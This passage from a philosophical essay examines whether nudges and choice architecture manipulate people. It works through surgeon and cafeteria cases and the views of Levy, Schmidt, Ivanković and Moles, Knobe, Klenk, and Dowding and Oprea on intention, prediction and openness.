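Wilkinson has a narrower intention in mind, which is to get people to act in one particular way. He doesn't think an employer manipulates anyone if she makes pension enrolment automatic but wants staff who have good reasons not to save to leave the plan. He contrasts her with nudgers who say they will regulate if nudging fails, since they clearly want a particular result. Even they manipulate people only if they also use a manipulative method. That seems right, because Hall might want a particular result just as much as Reed does.

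Reed uses a bias to influence her patient. She chose her sentence because he would respond differently to another sentence that reports the same fact. If both surgeons learned that the research was wrong and that patients respond identically to the two wordings, Hall would carry on as before, but Reed would lose her reason for choosing the sentence and would have to look for another way to influence him.

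This is the most plausible version of the reply. It doesn't count honest advice as manipulation, it distinguishes between the two surgeons, and it applies even when the designer and the chooser want the same thing. In his review of Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes how being nudged this way feels. Automatic enrolment relies on the laziness that stopped him saving, without teaching him to think about retirement, and he objects that "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else".

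Waldron also describes officials who choose figures much as Reed does. American adults report about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and in 2010 crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,228 people, or roughly one death for every 11,000 episodes. Lawmakers instead say that alcohol is responsible for nearly a third of traffic deaths. This is true, but people can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous a single drunken drive is. Waldron grants that his complaint can sound hysterical when applied to one sensible nudge. He is more worried about a world in which experts arrange almost every choice this way.

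Parmer's surgeon is a harder case, because she picks her wording to offset what she expects to be her patient's exaggerated fear of a feeding tube. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, describes paternalistic framing as an attempt to correct flaws in people's deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause them. Hausman and Welch look favourably on measures that only counteract a weakness, such as cooling-off periods, but those don't push people towards either option. The surgeon does push her patient towards one, and she doesn't ask him first. If she is right that his fear is exaggerated, that seems at most a small wrong, and she may have a good enough reason to commit it.

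Reed may also intend an outcome that her patient would reject. Since his answer depends on which sentence he hears, a better test is what he would say if he heard both figures and had a week to think. If he would agree, Reed has steered him towards his own considered choice. If he would refuse because he would rather have a few quiet months at home, and Reed knows this, she has done something much worse.

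The philosopher Mark White thinks that nudging generally has this fault. *The richness of personal interests* (White 2013) argues that policymakers necessarily substitute their own idea of people's interests for the people's own, and then steer them with psychological tactics. White thinks that only the person choosing can know when a choice is bad by his own standards. A planner who sees a woman going to a doughnut shop may not know that she has a crush on the cashier, an example that appears in an Independent Institute review of White's book *The Manipulation of Choice*. The reviewer finds White's point plausible but thinks he overstates it by saying that nobody else can know a person's interests. The reviewer seems right, because a patient can tell his surgeon what he cares about.

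White's charge is about the goal, so a designer can sometimes answer it by finding out what people want. An employer who introduces automatic enrolment because her staff keep saying they wish they saved more isn't imposing a goal on them, but she may still be exploiting their inertia. Hausman and Welch combine these two complaints when they object to using inattention to get people to make a choice "they do not judge to be best". Reed could exploit a bias without imposing a goal, or the reverse.

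### Whether there is a bias to exploit

The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that a surgeon like Reed has to be exploiting anything. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he says he used to accept the unavoidability argument because he thought that people are partly irrational, that something will always take advantage of this, and that it might as well be for their good. He now thinks critics and defenders of nudging share a mistaken view of the mind. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, and that the quick, automatic processes these nudges act on are a kind of reasoning.

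Levy's main idea is that a frame or a default works as an implicit recommendation. Speakers tend to highlight an option when they think it is a good one, and listeners notice this. A patient who hears "survive" may gather that his surgeon favours the operation, and giving weight to a surgeon's opinion is sensible. He can consistently agree to an operation when a surgeon recommends it and refuse the same operation when she doesn't.

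Levy applies this to an experiment in which researchers asked lung specialists whether they would order a CT scan for a patient, and 54% said yes. When told that the scan had been ordered but not yet done, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

If Levy is right about framing, the moral assessment of the two surgeons is almost reversed. A patient who takes the wording as a recommendation understands Reed correctly, because she favours the operation, but misreads Hall, who is only repeating the clinic's sentence. Reed may think she is exploiting a bias when she is actually giving advice indirectly.

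Whether this clears her depends on why she favours the operation. If she thinks it is best for the patient, her hint is useful evidence, but if she favours it because the clinic pays her for each operation, she has misled him. Levy can accept this, because he thinks people can nudge disrespectfully, just as they can lie or argue misleadingly. *Nudges to reason* (Levy 2017), a reply to a critic, similarly allows that nudges meant to help people respond to evidence may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways, but denies that this should make us particularly worried about nudges.

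Levy's account fits some nudges better than others. When officials draw lots for the order of names on a ballot, being listed first isn't a recommendation. Levy says that a generally sound habit misfires here, but a manipulator can exploit a habit that misfires predictably. The account also doesn't fit employees who stay in a pension plan because they never opened the envelope containing the form. They can't have taken the default as advice, so an employer who counts on them not to open it is exploiting their inertia, even if Levy is right about everyone who reads the form.

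### What the patient has lost

Even if Reed does exploit a bias, her patient heard the same words as Hall's patient and had the same information, options and chance of surviving. Hausman and Welch say that nudging can diminish people's autonomy, by which they mean control over their own evaluations and deliberation. But the wording influenced Hall's patient just as much, so he doesn't seem to have had any more of this control than Reed's patient.

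One response is that Reed's patient has lost nothing, and that Reed's intention matters only to what we should think of her. T. M. Scanlon defends a view like this in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). He borrows an example from Judith Thomson, in which a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought that the drug will kill him, which is a serious fault in her. But if it is permissible to give him the drug, he shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

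Scanlon thinks people go wrong here because they use moral principles for two purposes, to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody else decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Looking back, we may say he was wrong to put money first. But if he had asked beforehand why he had to keep the promise, the answer would have been that he had promised, not that breaking it would mean acting for money.

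Reed might likewise ask a colleague whether she may tell her patient that 90% survive. It would be odd for the colleague to answer that this depends on her motives, or that Hall should tell the patient instead. Moschella reports a similar test by the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who compares cases that differ only in the agent's intention and finds no difference in whether the act seems permissible. Hall and Reed are almost such a pair. If Scanlon and Steinhoff are right, P4 may be true of what Reed does, even if we would rather have Hall as our surgeon.

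Other philosophers disagree. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points out that many moral beliefs that have been fairly stable across times and cultures seem to presuppose that intention can affect whether an act is permissible. An example from Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, is closer to Reed's case. A man tells a woman's friends, in front of her, that she entered a talent competition and the judges threw her out in the preliminary round. What he says is true, and her friends would have found out eventually, but he says it purely to humiliate her. Lillehammer thinks that anyone who understands that the humiliation was deliberate knows what was wrong with the act and needs no deeper explanation.

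It seems that saying something true can wrong a person because of the reason for saying it. But an act is *deliberate* humiliation only if the person intends to humiliate. If manipulation also requires a particular intention, Reed has manipulated her patient and Hall hasn't, although they said the same thing. Some philosophers deny that it does, so Lillehammer's example can't settle the matter by itself.

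The patient's best complaint is probably one that Scanlon can accept. He agrees that intentions can matter when someone relies on a false belief about them. In one of his examples, a man describes his election strategy to a close friend, without knowing that she means to run for the same post. In another, someone tells his troubles to a friend who plans to turn them into a comic novel. It would be wrong for either friend to let the conversation continue, because the person talking would stop if he knew the friend's intention.

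Reed's patient presumably assumes that Reed is choosing her words to inform him. If he had known that she was choosing them to get him to say yes, he might have asked how many people die, or gone to see another doctor. So he has lost a chance to protect himself. Hall's patient assumes the same about Hall and is roughly right.

If this is correct, P4 is false at least where people rely on someone not to steer them. The wrong is then a kind of misleading, which Reed could avoid by saying that she favours surgery and chose her words accordingly. How serious the wrong is also depends on what people expect. Supermarket customers know that the shop puts things where they will sell, so they have less to complain about than a patient does. Carolyn's pupils probably assume nothing about how she decides where to put the carrots.

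### Being subject to someone else's power

Reed's intention also gives her patient a reason to worry about what she will do next. If the survival figure hadn't worked, she might have tried something else, whereas Hall would probably have accepted his answer. This suggests that imposing one's will on someone can also be understood in terms of power rather than any single intention.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, thinks Hausman and Welch are worried about the relationship between the nudger and the person nudged. He thinks this relationship is bad when one person has the power to influence another's life and the other doesn't control that power, which he calls alien control. Schmidt takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that being free means not being under anyone's uncontrolled power, even power that is never used. Interference doesn't make someone unfree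 in this sense if he controls it. For example, a man who wants to eat less sugar might ask his partner to lock the candy cabinet and keep the key, on the understanding that she'll return it at 24 hours' notice.

Schmidt says that only intentional nudges can impose someone's will, but his account doesn't separate the two surgeons as neatly as this suggests. If Hall knows about framing, she could start choosing her words for their effect at any time, and her patient couldn't stop her. She has the same power as Reed but hasn't used it. Her patient is safer if she has to keep to the standard wording and someone independent checks it. Without that check, the clinic may have chosen the wording because it secures consent, and then Hall is innocently carrying out the clinic's plan.

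Schmidt argues that a government can nudge people without alien control if it meets two conditions, transparency and democratic control. For a nudge to be transparent, a watchful person should be able to spot it with reasonable effort and understand its purpose, both before and after the government introduces it. Not everyone has to notice every nudge. A general announcement that the government uses subliminal messages would not be enough, because nobody could detect the individual messages. A change from opt-in to opt-out would usually pass. Schmidt thinks most people can understand such a change more easily than car safety rules or the European Union's farm policy.

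Democratic control requires citizens to share influence over the nudging equally and to be able to push it in a direction they want. This requires courts, regulators and campaign groups that can challenge what officials do, as well as elections, although citizens needn't consent to each nudge. Schmidt thinks nudges are well suited to this kind of control, partly because a school or hospital can introduce them locally, where student representatives or an ethics board can object. Carolyn could probably meet both conditions if her school district published her layouts with the reasons for them and gave parents a real chance to contest the layouts.

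Some critics, including Bovens, worry that nudges will stop working if people can see them. Schmidt cites an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues on advance directives, in which people say what medical care they want if they later become unable to decide. Telling people about the default did not make it less effective. He also cites Brian Wansink's work on serving bowls, which deserves little weight after Wansink's retractions. If openness does weaken some nudges, Schmidt thinks we should accept the loss of effectiveness.

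These conditions may not satisfy someone who voted against a nudge and still finds officials relying on his inertia. Schmidt can reply that people who lose votes also have to pay taxes and wear seat belts. But Hausman and Welch think that shaping people's choices may be more insidious than openly restricting them. They say a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least decided to do so, unlike someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message on television. Schmidt also sets aside whether nudges are unduly manipulative, so a nudge could meet both of his conditions and still exploit a bias.

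Private companies do worse by his standard. They rarely publish their marketing strategies, and they answer more to their shareholders than to their customers, so he concludes that their nudges typically fail both conditions. He uses this to argue for more public nudging, such as plain cigarette packets, stricter default privacy settings and traffic-light labels on food. His argument is a problem for anyone who objects to government nudges because of alien control but doesn't object to what the subscription company does with its cancel button.

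Surgeons may not do much better than companies. Schmidt admits that framing can be harder to spot than other nudges, and he advises more care with it where incentives are poor and oversight is weak, as is arguably true of American health care. A patient who has read about framing will know that the word "survive" might influence him, but he can't tell from Reed's sentence why she chose it, because Hall's sentence is identical.

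## The reply from reliable prediction

Dr Hall repeated her clinic's standard sentence out of habit. Suppose she now reads the research on framing. Whether she keeps the sentence or changes it, she will know roughly what effect her wording will have, so she no longer looks so different from Dr Reed.

Ivanković and Moles base their defence of choice architecture on designers in Hall's new position. They think Hausman and Welch's objection, that calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another, still counts against some designers, but not against one who can reliably predict the effects of every available arrangement, including the one that results if she changes nothing.

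### The argument and its cases

Ivanković and Moles distinguish control over a layout from control over its effects. Anyone who runs a cafeteria has the first kind, because she can move the dishes. She has the second only if she can also predict how the layout will affect what people eat. Ivanković and Moles think the second kind is what worries people who call nudges manipulative.

Their reasoning has five steps.

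1. A designer controls an arrangement's effects on choices if she can bring it about or prevent it, and can predict what it will do.
2. Some designers can predict the effects of every arrangement open to them, including the existing one.
3. Such a designer has to settle on one of these arrangements, so she controls the effects whatever she does.
4. She can't be at fault for what she can't avoid.
5. So it makes little moral difference whether she changes the arrangement or leaves it, and critics can object only to the direction in which it steers people.

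Step 4 applies P3 to control instead of influence. Step 3 is new. If Ivanković and Moles are right, some designers can't avoid knowingly influencing people, which would give P4 the independent support it has lacked.

Three cafeteria managers illustrate the argument. One of them, Carolyn, has been demoted from running food services for a whole school system to managing a single cafeteria. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article about visual cues that promote healthy eating and complains that she is manipulating him. She replies that she has to use some layout, and that she has a fairly good idea how any layout would steer her customers.

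Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of only one arrangement, which he tries out in his own cafeteria. Ivanković and Moles think the customer would have a legitimate complaint against Bill, because he could have used another layout without controlling what anyone ate.

The customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. Her remaining staff, who know nothing about behavioural science, accidentally put up almost the same layout. The third manager, James, who is as expert as Carolyn, then takes over, sees what the layout does and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has exactly as much to complain about under James as under Carolyn.

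James's case is the most persuasive of the three. Someone who objects to Carolyn but not to James has to explain why it matters so much that she moved the dishes and he didn't. Some people think causing an effect is worse than allowing it, but that distinction doesn't help with a new building or a new regulation that needs a default, because there is no existing arrangement to leave alone.

Ivanković and Moles also consider whether designed layouts might influence people more than unplanned ones, and answer that this varies. Suppose Carolyn's customers want balanced diets, but her predecessor, who wasn't trying to influence anyone, left the desserts where people find them hard to resist. If Carolyn moves the desserts, the new layout may well influence her customers less than the old one did.

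In this argument, Ivanković and Moles take no position on what designers should aim for. If one cafeteria has an unplanned layout and another has one that promotes healthy food, they claim only that being unplanned doesn't count in the first layout's favour, not that the second cafeteria is right to promote health.

Grill reaches a similar conclusion without requiring reliable prediction. He thinks the intention to influence people by designing their surroundings is never a problem by itself. If he chooses between two warning signs for a power station and picks the one more likely to make people careful, nobody could object. That is true, but people can see what a warning sign is for, so critics who object to relying on people's inattention can agree with Grill about the sign.

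### How much a designer has to know

Carolyn needs only a "fairly good idea" of the effects. Ivanković and Moles explain this as a good record of predicting which option an arrangement will help most and which it will hurt most. She can make occasional mistakes, and she doesn't need to know what any particular customer will do. Casino designers don't know who will stay at the roulette table, but they can still arrange the casino so that most gamblers lose money.

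Sometimes the condition is easy to meet because there are few options. Ivanković and Moles imagine a prison warden who has only green and red paint, and good evidence that one colour calms prisoners and the other makes them more aggressive. The warden can predict the effects of both colours without being an expert on behaviour in general.

Another of Ivanković and Moles's examples requires a much harder prediction. Carolyn wants to promote a vegan dish in a community of meat eaters and can put it in either of two prominent places. She predicts that customers may notice and resist the steering in the more prominent one, so she chooses the other. Hardly anyone could make that prediction reliably from the published research, in which even the average effect of rearranging food is in doubt. Ivanković and Moles say that defaults and cafeterias fit their condition best. They seem right about pension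 defaults, but cafeterias are a doubtful example.

Pawińska (2026), in *Nudge Without Evidence*, argues more generally that nudges without rigorous evidence behind them often fail to produce predictable results. One of her reasons is that controlled trials work poorly in complex settings, where the control group may not be isolated from the intervention and conditions change over time. Another is that researchers have reputations and funding to protect, which discourages them from reporting nudges that backfired.

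A manager can avoid some of these problems by testing her own layouts, but she can test only a few of the possible ones. In a footnote, Ivanković and Moles discuss a similar case, Bridget, who can predict the effects of several techniques but not of her other options. They say she falls below the threshold, because she could still choose an arrangement whose effects she doesn't know. They add that her knowledge still matters, since asking her to refrain would mean giving up more of the good she could have done. Most real designers are probably in Bridget's position, so the full defence may cover little more than simple choices, such as a pension default or a pair of percentages.

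*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a different doubt about the older argument from unavoidability. It accepts that framing effects are systematic but denies that they are pervasive enough for rewording to sway every choice. It also considers the reply that some choices still need a default.

This creates a difficulty for Ivanković and Moles too. A designer who can predict the effects of every arrangement can also predict which one will affect people least, so her knowledge makes it easier to avoid steering them. Ivanković and Moles could answer that a designer who chooses the least influential layout is still controlling its effects. But the disgruntled customer would presumably be satisfied if Carolyn used her control to leave his choice of lunch almost entirely up to him.

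### The expert and the novice

Suppose Bill and Carolyn run identical cafeterias. Both put the carrots at eye level because they know this sells more carrots. Their customers see the same shelf and eat the same lunches. By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, only Bill's customers have a complaint, because Carolyn also knows what would have happened if she had put the carrots somewhere else.

This is more reasonable than it sounds. Bill could have used a layout whose effects he didn't know, an option Carolyn didn't have. People generally excuse someone for what she couldn't avoid and blame someone who could have avoided the same thing.

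But Bill could clear himself of the complaint just by going back to Heuristics School and learning enough about what the other layouts do. He could leave the shelf as it is, keep the same reason for arranging it that way, tell his customers nothing and care no more about them than before. It is strange that someone could become entitled to steer people by getting better at it. By Schmidt's standard, which is how much uncontrolled power one person has over another, customers should worry more about Carolyn than about Bill, because she can steer them in many directions and he can steer them in only one.

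Bill would also have created his own predicament, and P3 seems to excuse people only for things they didn't make unavoidable themselves. Ivanković and Moles could reply that nobody should have to stay ignorant to avoid blame. That seems right, but the customer is complaining about how Carolyn used her knowledge of behaviour, not that she acquired it.

Ivanković and Moles prefer experts for a practical reason. If someone with behavioural knowledge is going to run the cafeteria anyway, they would rather it be Carolyn, because she is less likely to do harm by mistake. This is a good reason to hire her, but it doesn't explain why the same shelf arrangement is manipulative in Bill's cafeteria but not in hers.

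Carolyn also has a way out similar to Bill's. She could arrange the food for an unrelated reason, such as how far her staff have to carry it. She would still foresee the effects on her customers, but without intending them. Ivanković and Moles therefore have to show that, for someone with her knowledge, foreseeing an effect is morally much the same as intending it.

### Foreseen effects and intended effects

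A person intends an effect if she acts to bring it about, and merely foresees it if she expects it but doesn't aim at it. Many philosophers think it can be worse to intend a harm than to foresee it. Ivanković and Moles suggest that the difference shrinks when the designer is fairly certain of the effects. They give two reasons for this, though they don't claim to settle whether intending a harm can be worse than foreseeing it.

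The first comes from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whose book *Good Ethics and Bad Choices* (2021) they quote. She writes that once behavioural science shows how choices are affected, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". It becomes harder for designers to claim they didn't know what their arrangements would do. Since they have to set things up somehow, they are forced to shape choices one way or another.

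She is right that knowledge removes an excuse. If Hall has read the research, she can't claim that she didn't know what effect her sentence would have. But it doesn't follow that she is trying to get her patients to agree. A teacher who sets a hard exam may be certain that some pupils will fail, but nobody would say that she set it to make them fail. A designer who knows the effects of her options has to choose knowingly, and that makes the effects intentional only "in a sense".

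The second consideration is an experiment from *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and starts the programme for the profit. Of the people who read this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the programme *helps* the environment, and he cares just as little. Of the people who read that one, 77% said he did not help the environment intentionally.

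Knobe then asked 42 other people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill because he wants to capture it, without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not move them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

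Ivanković and Moles take this as partial confirmation that foreseeing can be on a par with intending. They grant in a footnote that people usually don't see foreseen benefits this way, which is a large concession because nudges are usually meant to benefit people. Suppose one manager puts the fruit by the till because the shelf fits there, expecting customers to eat better as a result, and another puts it there to get them to eat better. If people judge these managers as they judged the chairman, they will say that only the second improved her customers' diets intentionally.

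Later studies have made the concession more important. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, a record of attempts to repeat Knobe's study, lists two successful replications, one with a somewhat stronger effect than the original. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, of whom 90.5% called the harm intentional and only 7.5% called the help intentional. One contrary study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, split 416 Iranian students across sixteen scenarios, with 26 reading each, and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence against the much larger German study.

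The disgruntled customer may not regard Carolyn's steering as a benefit. Knobe found that people's judgments of whether an effect is intentional depend on whether they think it is good or bad, so someone who resents being steered might call the steering intentional even if Carolyn only foresaw it. That would give Ivanković and Moles their parity between foreseen and intended steering, but it wouldn't help Carolyn, because people blamed the chairman for a harm he merely foresaw and didn't excuse anyone for an intended one. If foreseen steering is as bad as intended steering, the manager who arranges the food for convenience may be as much at fault as Carolyn.

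Surveys of this kind are also limited because, as Knobe points out, ordinary language doesn't have the final say on what is intentional. It has even less authority over what is permissible. Ivanković and Moles place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that intentions still matter to permissibility when effects are predictable. But they haven't shown that intentions stop mattering when effects are certain, and examples like Lillehammer's deliberate humiliation suggest that they still matter. The man who told a woman's friends about her failed audition could have been just as certain of the effect if he had mentioned it for some innocent reason.

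### If the bias disappeared

Reed and Hall differed in what they would have done if framing had no effect. One can also ask whether a designer who predicts everything would keep her arrangement if the bias disappeared.

Suppose that children start taking the same food wherever it is on the shelf. One version of James would still leave the layout alone, because rearranging it would take all afternoon. Another version had planned to move the carrots nearer the kitchen to save his staff some walking, and left them at eye level only because children eat more of them there. He would now move them. Both versions predict the same effects and leave the food where it is, but only the second relies on the children's inattention. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge that it may be unclear whether their James intends the effects or merely foresees them. Their argument treats the two versions alike, but a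 critic has a reason to treat the second like Carolyn.

As it stands, though, the test fails some designers it shouldn't. A surgeon might give her patient both figures because she knows that either one alone would sway him. She wouldn't bother giving both if framing had no effect, so she fails the test, even though she is trying to protect him from the bias.

A better version of the test is whether the designer's *purpose* would fail if the bias disappeared. This surgeon doesn't want the wording to sway her patient's decision, and without the bias it wouldn't. Reed's purpose, getting a yes, would fail without the bias. Carolyn's would fail too, since the children would go back to ignoring the carrots. The test identifies designers who need the bias, however much they can predict. It doesn't show that they do wrong. Carolyn may have an excellent reason to rely on the children's inattention,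 but she can't say that her knowledge forced her to.

In another footnote, Ivanković and Moles allow that intentions might matter when someone inflicts a harm as a means to something good, but they say that none of their examples is like this. Hausman and Welch would reply that Carolyn uses her customers' inattention as a means to better diets, and that bypassing people's judgment in this way is itself the wrong. Ivanković and Moles can exclude Carolyn's case only if they have already decided that steering people through a bias does them no harm.

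Their conclusion that critics can object only to the direction of the steering also seems too narrow. Suppose the company with the pale grey cancel button has tested every colour scheme and sells a savings plan most of its customers will be glad to have kept. The direction is good, but customers can still complain that the page misleads them. Ivanković and Moles might count this as a complaint about what the arrangement promotes, since they allow that a designer may need reasons she could give in public. But if so, an objection to the direction can include a charge of manipulation.

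### What designers contribute

Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices* (2022) gives a different argument for deliberate design. She responds to the objection that a designer who shapes choices on purpose replaces the chooser's judgment with her own. Pedersen argues that because designers unavoidably contribute to what other people choose, they may consider what they are contributing to. In her view, the decision whether to contribute to other people's behaviour in this way is often within a designer's "legitimate sphere of control", and she includes states among such designers.

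One of her examples of a nudge is making cigarettes less visible in supermarkets. An owner might move them into a closed cupboard because she doesn't want her shop to help sell them. She needn't have any view about whether a particular customer should smoke. She is deciding what she will take part in, as someone might refuse to drive a friend to a casino, and the customer can still ask for a packet.

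This has an advantage over the argument from prediction. It doesn't seem to require the owner to know what every other display would do, so it would presumably protect Bill as well as Carolyn. It therefore avoids the odd result that the same shelf is objectionable in one cafeteria but not in the other.

How far the defence reaches depends on what the designer is entitled to decide. A shop owner has a good deal of freedom over her shelves, but an election official has no such freedom over the order of names on a ballot, because the ballot isn't hers to use for her own ends. Grill similarly says that an agent may shape an environment it has a right to regulate, but not for aims outside its legitimate concerns. The surgeon is somewhere between the shop owner and the official. She may decide which operations she is willing to perform, but she owes her patient the odds in a form he can use.

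Pedersen's defence also seems stronger for designers who withhold their help than for those who want a particular result. If their choices of design stopped affecting people, the shop owner would have what she wanted, because her shelves would no longer help to sell cigarettes, but Reed would not, because she wants her patient to agree. Reed could still say that she was only deciding whether to contribute to her patient's agreement, but he would have good reason to think that she was deciding for him.

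### Answering for an arrangement one keeps

If these objections fail and Ivanković and Moles are right, their argument would clear Carolyn of one charge but make her responsible for more. They write that she "must answer for the ways in which these environments have been arranged", though not for having arranged them in the first place. On their view, James has to answer for a layout he never touched. They cite the philosopher Yashar Saghai, who holds a designer or her superior accountable for serious adverse effects that she predicted but did not intend.

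An employer who inherited an opt-in pension plan and has seen figures like Madrian and Shea's can't defend opt-in by saying that it leaves people alone. If she keeps it, she needs a reason, perhaps that many of her staff have expensive debts to pay off first. Grill argues that if a choice context can be changed at no cost, leaving it as it is requires justification in just the same way as changing it. He adds that this doesn't follow merely from nudging being unavoidable, because something could be unavoidable and need no justification.

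If changing an arrangement and knowingly keeping it are morally on a par, the consequence is less welcome to some companies than to Carolyn. Suppose a redesign of the subscription company's website accidentally makes the cancel button hard to see. Cancellations fall, and the company works out why but leaves the page alone. On that view, the company is as answerable for the button as if it had hidden it on purpose.

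The person in charge also does not have to understand the effects personally. In a footnote, Ivanković and Moles extend their argument to an official who employs knowledgeable managers and can tell them what to do. An executive whose analysts measure how each page affects subscribers is in the same position, and so is an AI developer that tests how its system's wording affects users.

By Ivanković and Moles's definition, a designer could escape the responsibility that comes with control by not finding out what an arrangement does. If the subscription company stopped recording which page people were on when they gave up, it would no longer control the effects. Ignorance is a poor excuse when the company could have learned the effects in an afternoon, but explaining why requires a standard for what designers ought to find out, and an argument about what they can already predict doesn't provide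 one.

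## Manipulation without an intention to exploit

Suppose an employer tries two pension forms and keeps the one that enrols more of her staff, without knowing that it works through their inertia. She can't be intending to exploit a bias she doesn't know is involved. Ivanković and Moles's defence doesn't cover her either, because she knows the effects of only two of the forms she could have used. Her staff may still feel that something is wrong, because she chose the form for how many people it enrolled and never asked whether it helped them decide.

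### Influence that disregards people's reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk would say that this employer manipulates her staff. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and she disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for it. She needn't be aware of her disregard. It is enough that she would have used the method even if it had shown the person no reasons.

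The employer may know that her staff have excellent reasons to save. Klenk thinks she may still be manipulating them, because that depends on whether she cares about showing them those reasons. He puts parents of small children and paternalist choice architects in the same position. They care whether the child or the customer has a reason to eat the vegetables, but they choose whatever method gets them to eat the vegetables.

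Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, turns this into a test of whether the influencer would have switched to another method if the one she used had not revealed any reasons. If she would have carried on regardless, she manipulates. A method reveals reasons if it makes the person being influenced more likely to do what his reasons support because he recognises them. The method needn't be an argument, since a picture or a show of emotion can also help someone see his situation.

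Klenk adds that the method must actually reveal reasons, which seems too strict. A surgeon who sincerely tries to explain the odds but confuses her patient with jargon would fail this condition, yet saying that she manipulated him would be odd. Elsewhere in the paper, Klenk speaks of *attempting* to pick a method that reveals reasons, which is more plausible.

On this account, people can be manipulated even when they reason well. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. She exploits no bias in the voters, but Klenk still thinks she manipulates them, because she uses good arguments only as long as they win votes.

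Dropping the requirement of an intention to exploit doesn't remove intention altogether. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish the claim that a manipulator must be capable of acting intentionally from the claim that she must have an intention with a particular content, such as getting her target to break some norm of good reasoning. They discuss the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that manipulation has to be intentional. Kate Manne, however, argues that people can manipulate unwittingly.

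Klenk's definition partly explains both reactions. A woman who sulks until her husband gives in must want him to give in, or she isn't trying to influence him. But she needn't intend to trick him, or think of her sulking as manipulation.

### Why manipulation need not be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that manipulation is hidden influence. If they are right, a designer could avoid the charge of manipulation by telling people what she has done. Klenk argues that they are wrong, partly by using counterexamples. In one, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though it may be obvious to her throughout what he is doing. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of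 her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his reason.

Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on such examples. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation whenever the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think of it. Whether the salesman was manipulative would then depend on how alert the buyer was, or on luck. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman did. He also worries that buyers who could have spotted the trick would share the blame for it, and that governments would find it easier to educate buyers than to restrain salesmen.

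A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, which would handle the case of the alert buyer. Klenk replies that some of the view's defenders reject this change, but that gives nobody else a reason to reject it. In Radim Belohrad's version, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the influence may be open as long as the intention behind it is covert. The father remains a problem for both versions because he isn't trying to hide his influence or his intention.

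### Suitable reasons and honesty

The political scientist Keith Dowding and the philosopher Alexandra Oprea proposed another account in 2024. Like Klenk, they focus on the influencer rather than on how alert the target is, but they give openness a much larger role. They begin with speech and set two conditions.

- **Suitable reasons.** The speaker must herself regard the reasons she offers as supporting her conclusion, even if she has other reasons for not accepting it.
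- **Testimonial honesty.** She must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide anything that bears on her intentions.

Influence is manipulative to some degree if it fails either condition, and not manipulative otherwise. The reasons don't have to be good. A woman who recommends vaccination because none of her vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 is arguing badly, but she manipulates nobody if the argument convinces her too. Dowding and Oprea also discuss a British tax letter telling late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time, which raised the payment rate by 4.5%. They find it plausible that the letter is not manipulative. The officials would have to believe the figure, consider it relevant, and think that other people's paying is some reason to pay.

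Dr Reed says "90% survive" to get the patient to agree, but she presumably thinks a 90% survival rate is a reason to have the operation, so she meets the first condition. She seems to fail the second, because she conceals why she chose that wording. Dr Hall, who repeats the clinic's sentence out of habit, has no such motive to conceal.

Arranging a shelf, unlike saying something, doesn't openly offer anyone a reason. Dowding and Oprea call this situational influence, which means arranging someone's situation to get him to choose something. A manager who gives no reasons can't be intending to give truthful and relevant ones. They conclude that situational influence is generally manipulative, however kind the motive, unless the reasons for it are evident or the designer supplies them. Singapore's government supplies them for organ donation by writing to citizens and permanent residents over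 21 about the default.

This is awkward for the unavoidability argument. Carolyn has to put something at eye level, but she doesn't have to keep quiet about why she put the carrots there. If Dowding and Oprea are right, she can appeal to P3 to excuse influencing the children somehow, but not to excuse keeping quiet about her reasons.

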